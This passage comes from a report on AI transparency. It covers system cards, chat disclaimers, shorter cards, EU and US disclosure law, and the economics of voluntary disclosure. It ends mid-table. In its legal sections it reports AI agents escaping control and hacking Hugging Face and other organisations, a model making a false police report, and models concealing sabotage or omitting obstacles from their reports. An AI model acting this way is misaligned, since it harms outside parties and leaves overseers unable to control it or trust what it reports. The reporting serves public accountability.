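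Even someone who finds the card often can't tell whether its results apply to the product. *Evaluation Cards* examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was missing from 93.9%. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both a developer and an outsider, outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers reported none. The data come from leaderboards and other public sources as well as developers' documents, so they don't measure system cards alone.

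Developers mostly test models without a human user, so publishing every setting would still leave another mismatch between testing and use. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. The three models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group using their usual resources. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. But most of the gap arose in the exchange between person and model, so a newer model with a better test score would not necessarily close it.

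The claim that deployers seldom pass on a card's findings has the weakest support. Partnership on AI notes that large companies vary significantly in what they disclose about AI and where. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies are rare for chatbots that organisations offer under their own names, and none of the 18 studies in their table examines whether the organisation told users about the model's test results. The claim is still plausible because the company that would have to publish the warning is also trying to sell the product. Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing a tool as reliable can suppress the caution a disclaimer is meant to create.

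### The warning under the chat box

The shop owner probably sees a single line, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", instead of the finding. Kıyak and colleagues tested that warning in a randomised trial with medical students using ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues report that students who saw the warning took the chatbot's advice about as readily as students who didn't.

Other experiments in the review found that warnings can change people's attitudes without improving their decisions. Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI was an unreliable source. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims from AI. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer reduced excessive reliance in some set-ups, but it generally didn't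 help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have.

These results are unsurprising because the same line appears under every answer. The shop owner can learn from it that some answers are wrong but not which ones, so she can either check everything or carry on as before. Most people seem to carry on. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users checked what AI gave them.

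*The Transparency Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that disclaimers make people overconfident, but its evidence is too weak to establish that. The 52 respondents were mostly young, highly educated and comfortable with technology, and they rated their own trust on five-point scales. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone noticed or read the disclaimer, so the results can't separate the effect of reading it from the effect of overlooking it.

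Specific warnings have worked better. When Cabrera, Perer and Hong told participants which kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong, the participants caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations, however, made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations can make them feel complete.

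System cards already contain some of the material for specific warnings. The app's maker could turn OpenAI's finding into a sentence beside the result: "This app may not tell you about files it couldn't open. Check the list of statements below." That would take one line, like the general warning, but the shop owner would learn what the error is and where to look for it. People will tolerate only a limited number of such prompts. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that demanding constant checking burdens users, while merely signaling that an answer has sources may falsely reassure them.

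### Disclaimers inside answers

Chatbots can also put a warning in the answer, but on medical subjects they appear to do this much less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025. In early 2025, they gave each model 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, submitting each item three times. They counted a response as having a disclaimer if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

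| Year of the models' release | Answers to questions with a disclaimer | Answers about images with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | – |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | – |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. The risk of a question's subject doesn't explain whether the answer included a disclaimer. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in only 2.5% of answers about medicine safety and drug interactions, the lowest rate for any subject, and in 4.8% of answers about emergencies.

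The decline for questions is convincing, but its starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimer rate ranged from 80.7% on mental health to 0.3% on medicines. The 2025 figure for images, 1.05%, looks wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. That would still be a fall of almost half from 2023, and nearly all the remaining disclaimers would come from Gemini.

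Sharma and colleagues also chose not to count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers told the patient to consult a professional. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in the earlier study, clearly or urgently recommended seeing a professional in 89% of its answers.

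Both results can be right. The patients in the second study described undiagnosed symptoms, so referrals were to be expected, and "see a doctor" is arguably more useful than "I am an AI" because it tells the patient what to do. All four models also gave stronger advice in more urgent cases. However, the researchers judged about a third of the queries mild enough for online advice to suffice at first. If nearly every answer includes a referral, patients may learn to ignore the referrals.

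Disclaimers can also vary with the format of a question. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which covers low back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 100% to zero, although there were only five image questions. Disclaimers don't reliably mark dangerous answers either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies, and DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost unrelated to how often its answers were potentially harmful.

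There is little evidence that readers act on disclaimers consistently. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) presented 115 people with 15 chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Participants usually trusted accurate advice more, but 11% to 36% of them judged each piece of inaccurate advice to be accurate. The survey was exploratory and used imaginary situations. The wording of the disclaimers varied, the order of the conversations was fixed, and no clinician checked which advice was accurate.

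Sharma and colleagues recommend requiring a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer is better supported than requiring it in every answer. A fixed disclaimer would have the same weakness as the line under the chat box.

### Shorter and clearer cards

Another approach is to rewrite the documentation so that more people can use it. In the best test so far, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduced a short card and compared it with a full report. The card describes one use of AI, with its benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy, and a way to report problems. It avoids technical terms and has a code that readers can scan for the full report.

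The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States, including 105 members of the public who resembled the national population in age, sex and race. Each person read about two imaginary systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. They read the card for one system and the report for the other. After each reading, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

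| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers or compliance experts who had the report. The tasks differed slightly between groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that format mattered more than expertise. The card helped the specialists at least as much as everyone else, so a short version is useful to them too.

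The result is a limited guide to system cards. Emails scored higher if they covered risks and safeguards, which the card pairs in a single table, so part of the gain may come from copying its structure. The card also covered a supermarket checkout, which does only one job. A card of the same length for GPT-6.2 would have to leave out nearly everything, and someone would have to decide what to keep. Some participants already found the short card too simple for a serious decision. Bogucka and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people without expertise understood short model cards better than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones. Lower trust might be reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to prefer long cards.

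After the expert interviews, Crisan and colleagues built an interactive card for the same sentence-labelling model and showed it to 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in them. The card began with a plain summary and showed technical details only on request. Readers could type in their own sentences, see how the model labelled them and dispute the result. The card also displayed a warning when a result was based on too few examples.

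Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the new card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four said it gave too much information. Participants preferred the new card even without its interactive parts, so some of the benefit came from clearer writing and layout. The study measured the analysts' opinions, not whether they understood the model correctly. They were also more like deployers than like the shop owner, who is unlikely to test a model before using it to do her accounts.

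*Evaluation Cards* applies the idea of separate versions to test results. Its default view summarizes in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. Where the research view lists missing settings, the summary includes a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The website also has separate guides for the general public, journalists and policymakers. The team interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists but has not yet run systematic usability tests, so it is too early to say whether the public can use the summaries.

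Partnership on AI offers a way to decide what a short version should keep. In recommendations mainly about company reports for investors and other stakeholders, it warns that unnecessary detail can hide what matters. It borrows the idea of materiality from financial reporting, where information belongs in a report if leaving it out could change a reader's decision. By that test, the shop owner needs to know that the app may not mention unopened files, but she doesn't need the model's biology results.

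### Could experts read the cards instead?

Most people who take a medicine have never read a clinical trial, and few drivers have read a crash-test report. They rely on others who have. On this view, nobody needs to put a system card in front of the shop owner, provided that regulators, journalists and deployers read it and act on what they find. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make a related argument: no single report can serve every reader, and an individual user needs something very different from a business that deploys a model. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope advises it.)

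Making everyone read a 200-page card would waste their time, and many people wouldn't read even a good summary. But relying on experts works only if they can see enough to disagree with the developer, and at present they often can't. In *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Of 181 sets of results from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than the project's 5% threshold, so a second test is often informative.

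The experts would also have to look for the failures that ordinary users encounter. A regulator who checks a model card only for biological weapons and hacking risks won't protect the shop owner from an incomplete report. The Stanford index, whose scorers read developers' documents closely, has no indicator for hallucination or deception.

Models can also change quickly after release. A medicine stays the same after approval unless the manufacturer goes back to the regulator, but OpenAI made the free version of ChatGPT less accurate within three weeks of the previous update. A careful review of the earlier version would have been out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

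The comparison with medicines is weakest on the range of uses. A medicine has approved uses and a recommended dose, but people ask the same chatbot about tax, recipes and chest pain, and no regulator can test all of that. The deployer is better placed to test a model because it usually knows the task. The maker of the bookkeeping app could test it on real invoices, including some with missing statements, and either fix the problem or warn customers about it. To do this reliably, deployers would need access to the relevant results, a reason to pay for testing, and a willingness to tell customers about a weakness in their own product.

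Even then, some information would have to reach the user. Patients don't read trials, but they get a leaflet and can ask a pharmacist, because there are some precautions only they can take. Similarly, only the shop owner can decide whether to look at the list of statements before she files her accounts.

### How to read a card

A journalist, a deployer or a curious user who does open a card can look up a particular failure in five steps.

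1. **Match the version.** Find out which model the product uses and on what setting, then check that the card covers it. Someone on ChatGPT's free plan normally gets GPT-6 Luna, so the card for GPT-6 Astra is the wrong one. If a product doesn't name its model, ask the company that sells it.
2. **Find the failure.** Search for more than one term. Results on hallucination may appear under "factuality", and results on deception under "honesty" or "alignment". Then read what the testers counted as a failure, because a test of lying under instruction says little about unfinished work.
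3. **Find the denominator.** Check whether the rate is a share of claims, answers or questions, and how often the model declined to answer. It can help to turn the percentage into a frequency, such as 1 answer in 20 instead of 5%.
4. **Check who ran the test.** It may have been the developer, a company working for the developer or an independent group. If it was only the developer, look for an outside result on the same version.
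5. **Note what is absent.** Write down the question before opening the card, and check at the end whether the card answered it. A missing result doesn't show that the developer ran no test, or that the model is safe. The GPT-6.2 card would tell the shop owner that omitted obstacles have become more common, but not how often her bookkeeping app will omit one.

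## What does the law require developers to disclose, and does it reach users?

No law clearly required OpenAI to publish its finding that GPT-6.2 leaves obstacles out of its reports. The European Union and California both make developers document their models, but much of this documentation goes to regulators or business customers. Neither requires a developer to tell the public how often a model hallucinates or deceives its users.

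### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the high-risk systems covered by Annex IV, the list the Atlas borrowed from. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 sets out four main duties. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

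| What the developer must prepare | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Businesses that intend to build the model into their own systems |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Article 53 names no recipient |
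| A summary of the content used for training | The public |

Developers have to publish only the training summary. Any hallucination test would belong in the technical documentation, which regulators see only on request and must keep confidential.

Businesses that build on a model get less detail than regulators. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum they must receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, licence, input limits and the origin of its data. The list doesn't include test results or error rates, but Article 53 also requires the information to give these businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The maker of the bookkeeping app could reasonably argue that it needs to know about omitted obstacles. A developer could reply that a general warning about mistakes is enough, and the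 text doesn't settle the point.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A company that builds on such a model may therefore have no legal right to documentation of its limits. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful models, whose failures could do widespread harm. *EU AI Act*, an unofficial guide, gives the threshold as more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) during training.

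Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) says developers of these models must also test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Annex XI, which specifies the technical documentation, covers computing power, training time and energy use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. For systemic-risk models, it also requires a detailed account of evaluations and their results, including how the developer looked for limitations. This is the closest the rules for general-purpose models come to requiring a hallucination test, but the account still goes to regulators.

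A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream businesses. The chapter only encourages developers to consider publishing the information. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

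The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to systemic-risk models. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code uses "harmful manipulation" to mean attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so everyday deception, such as the chatbot misreporting its check of the receipts, is unlikely to count.

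The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

The European Commission's first formal cases will probably concern hacking by AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reported in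 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December.

The cases may depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts some research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A ruling on that question would matter for unreleased models, but users wouldn't learn anything from it about the error rates of the models they have.

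### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It focuses more than the EU's Act on what developers publish. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not cover models below the computing threshold, however many people use them.

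A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and secures its unreleased models. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. A system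 card counts as a transparency report if it contains all this. None of the required items covers hallucination, so OpenAI could remove the hallucination section from its next card and the card would still qualify.

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice would not meet this definition.

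Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is a "critical safety incident" if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other three kinds of incident require actual harm, such as death or injury caused by loss of control. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

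The public will not see these reports, because the statute exempts them from California's public records law. It also exempts the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send the state, normally every three months. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give lawmakers an annual report that combines and anonymises information about incidents. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years.

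Under these rules, the public learns little about a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI, for example, did not have to publish a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra, because the requirement applies only when a developer makes a model available to others. Any summary of catastrophic risk from internal use would have gone to the state confidentially.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban would not normally cover a false claim about how often a model hallucinates, because that claim does not concern catastrophic risk.

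The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 3%.

### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "High", and its framework called for extra safeguards against misbehaviour at that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

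OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect ones. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

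The second accusation, in September, is directly about documentation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The framework says the company will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four risk categories, the same four that the EU's Code names. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

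OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how the company's existing practices match particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories.

The accusation looks plausible, though it isn't proved. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to summarise the results of assessments made under it, though the law doesn't mention tiers. If OpenAI never assigned tiers, it may have broken the requirement to follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, a court would have to decide whether the results in its system cards were an adequate summary. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests related to loss of control, such as whether the model conceals sabotage.

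Neither accusation had led to a publicly known penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. After the first, the attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Both disputes also expose a weakness in the law's design. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston pointed out that companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. Breaches of precise promises are easier to catch, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague.

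Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered this a mistake. The hack killed or injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so under the law's definitions OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in the way the statute describes. OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

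When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied mainly on older law. The attorney general's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The unfair competition claim covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it could include a breach of SB 53. The state is seeking court orders, the return of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

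Part of the case is about whether OpenAI's public statements were true, which no transparency audit checks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed fewer incidents, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

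Four advocacy groups filed a similar case days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. The groups are asking for court orders, not damages.

### New York and the federal government

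New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The announced penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on safety frameworks.

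The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In October 2026, California said it had opposed three such attempts (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2026, however, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still advising California on how to put the law into practice.

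Federal policy on testing is much harder to examine. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended access three days later, after the government intervened on national security grounds. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says that the Commerce Department used export controls and that the models became available again on 1 July.

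As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests cover hallucination or deception, or what result would delay a model's release. Major AI companies have also signed a White House agreement to develop AI responsibly, but NPR notes that it is not binding.

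The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers, but it generally uses them after something has gone wrong. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry could reveal new facts, but the documents go to the agency, not to users.

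Consumer protection law can cover everyday failures that SB 53 does not. At least eight states were suing OpenAI before California did, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those states say ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs brought its own case under a state law that prohibits deceptive and unfair trade practices.

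These laws don't require a company to publish an error rate. They may even discourage it, since investigators can challenge a company that publishes a wrong figure. Publishing nothing is safer but still carries some risk, because leaving out an important fact can sometimes count as deception too.

### What the public has a right to know

| Rules | What must be public | What goes to regulators or business customers | Must the public learn how often a model hallucinates or deceives? |
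|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Test results; information on capabilities and limitations | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The same | Fuller test results, serious incidents | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to address systemic risk | Documentation form, full model report | No |
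| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report | Incident reports, risks from internal use | No, but a catastrophic-risk summary may cover some deception tests |
| New York RAISE Act, as announced | Safety protocols | Incident reports | No |
| Federal testing framework (voluntary) | Nothing known | Early access to models | No |
| Federal and state consumer protection law | No regular report | Whatever investigators demand | No, but a false rate could be illegal |

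One explanation for the last column is that these laws focus on catastrophes and let developers decide what to disclose about everyday failures. That is largely true of California's SB 53. Ziosi and her co-authors explain that the law is meant to produce evidence about severe risks that can guide later policy. Nearly all its disclosure duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The review could change which companies the law covers without adding any new kind of failure.

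The explanation works less well for the EU. Most duties in Article 53 of the AI Act apply to any general-purpose model, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe. The evaluation results that developers owe regulators could well include hallucination tests, but users don't see them because the law only requires developers to give them to regulators. Users do receive information directly under Article 50, but usually only that they are dealing with an AI system.

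Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate it is and how the provider measured this. The rule would cover a tool that screens job applicants, but not an ordinary chatbot. The instructions go to the deployer, such as an employer using the screening tool. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Still, Article 15 shows that lawmakers can demand an accuracy figure when a system has a defined task.

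There is a reasonable case for concentrating on catastrophic risks, because customers can't find out for themselves whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, whereas they can switch to a competitor if a model gives them wrong answers. But this assumes that they recognise the wrong answers, which the shop owner couldn't do from her app's report.

A better objection to requiring developers to publish error rates is that the rates could mislead, since a developer would choose a test and denominator that made its system look good. A useful law would have to specify the test as well as require publication.

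The EU could do part of this without rewriting the Act. Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, and set measurement methods that make documentation comparable. The Act mentions computing power and energy use in particular, but doesn't exclude other subjects. The Commission could therefore try to add a standard hallucination test to the information that businesses receive, which would give the maker of the bookkeeping app a figure for comparing models. To give the shop owner a right to the same figure, lawmakers would probably have to change Article 53 itself, because the two annexes cover only documents for regulators and businesses.

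California is also considering further legislation. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Such measures could make developers' claims about severe risks easier to check. But unless lawmakers also require companies to report ordinary errors, companies will still decide whether to publish findings like the one about GPT-6.2.

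## Do developers gain anything by being more transparent than their rivals?

The law lets developers keep most findings about everyday failures private, so whether they publish them depends partly on whether openness brings in business. If transparency makes customers choose one product over another, we would expect developers to advertise it and rivals to become more open in response.

IBM advertises its openness, but very little purchasing data shows that buyers reward it. The largest developers have not tried to catch up with the most open companies.

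### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that good firms will disclose their quality voluntarily, which puts pressure on the rest to follow. Suppose three developers sell models of quality 9, 6 and 3, and each point of quality is worth $1 to a buyer. Buyers know the three quality levels but not which developer has which. A developer can prove its quality or stay silent, but it can't lie.

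If three developers sell models worth $9, $6 and $3, and none discloses its model's quality, buyers will pay the average value, $6, for any of them. The best developer can get $9 by disclosing, so it does. Buyers then know that a silent developer's model must be worth $6 or $3, and they will pay only $4.50. The middle developer can now get $6 by disclosing, so it does too. Buyers who understand why the worst developer is still silent will pay it only $3. Economists call this process unravelling.

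The argument depends on buyers noticing when a developer hasn't disclosed. If they don't notice, they will keep paying $6 for any model whose quality they haven't seen. The best developer still gains by disclosing, but the middle one gains nothing, and the worst gets $6 for a model worth $3 by not disclosing.

Buyers must also be able to check what developers tell them. Otherwise the worst developer can claim a 9 as easily as the best, all three will do so, and buyers will ignore the claims and pay $6 for each model. Someone comparing hallucination rates from two companies' system cards has a similar problem, because the companies use different tests.

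Disclosure must also be cheap. If it costs $2, the best developer still prefers to disclose, because it keeps $7 instead of $6. But the middle developer would keep only $4, less than the $4.50 it gets by staying silent, so only the best developer discloses. If disclosure costs $4 and everyone starts out silent, even the best developer has no reason to disclose first.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested how people interpret silence in a laboratory experiment with 324 participants. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more when the guess was closer to the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was higher.

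Players revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s. They withheld most of the 2s, although in theory they should have revealed all of them. Withholding the 2s benefited them, because guessers who saw no number tended to guess too high.

Guessers became fully suspicious of silence only when the researchers told them the true number after every round. Giving them overall disclosure rates late in the session was not enough. An annual transparency audit gives the public something like those overall rates. A company that tests models on its own work gets feedback much closer to the round-by-round kind, whereas the shop owner may never learn which bank statements her app failed to open. This is one reason to expect business customers to penalize silent developers more than consumers do, although a guessing game can't show how much more.

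### Who advertises openness?

IBM says transparency has been one of the selling points of its Granite models "from the beginning". Heiko Ludwig, an IBM researcher, summed up its pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made." IBM promotes its record score of 95 in the Stanford index, and on one marketing page it adds that most other developers' scores fell. It was already promoting its score in 2024, when it was 64. A sponsored article on GovTech, a site for public-sector readers, described transparent models as "a sensible business decision" for IBM.

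According to IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, the company publishes machine-readable data about its Granite 4.0 models, which businesses can use to compare models and check them against internal safety and security policies. IBM also protects customers on its watsonx platform against copyright claims over material that Granite reproduces. That protection makes its statements about its training data more believable, since false ones could cost it money. But the protection doesn't cover customers when the model invents a fact, and IBM mostly advertises where its data came from, not how often Granite is wrong.

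Anthropic is a weaker example, because the praise for its "industry-leading transparency" comes from the Future of Life Institute, not from its own marketing. Anthropic and OpenAI both put safety sixth in the launch posts for their November models. If either company thought its safety documentation won many customers, it would have good reason to mention safety earlier.

### What do buyers reward?

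The best evidence that buyers value openness is indirect. Wan and colleagues grouped the 13 companies in the 2025 Stanford index by how they sell their models. Companies that offer only a mobile app count as consumer-focused, those that offer only direct access for software developers count as business-focused, and those that offer both count as hybrids.

| Main customers | Companies | Average score |
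|---|---|---|
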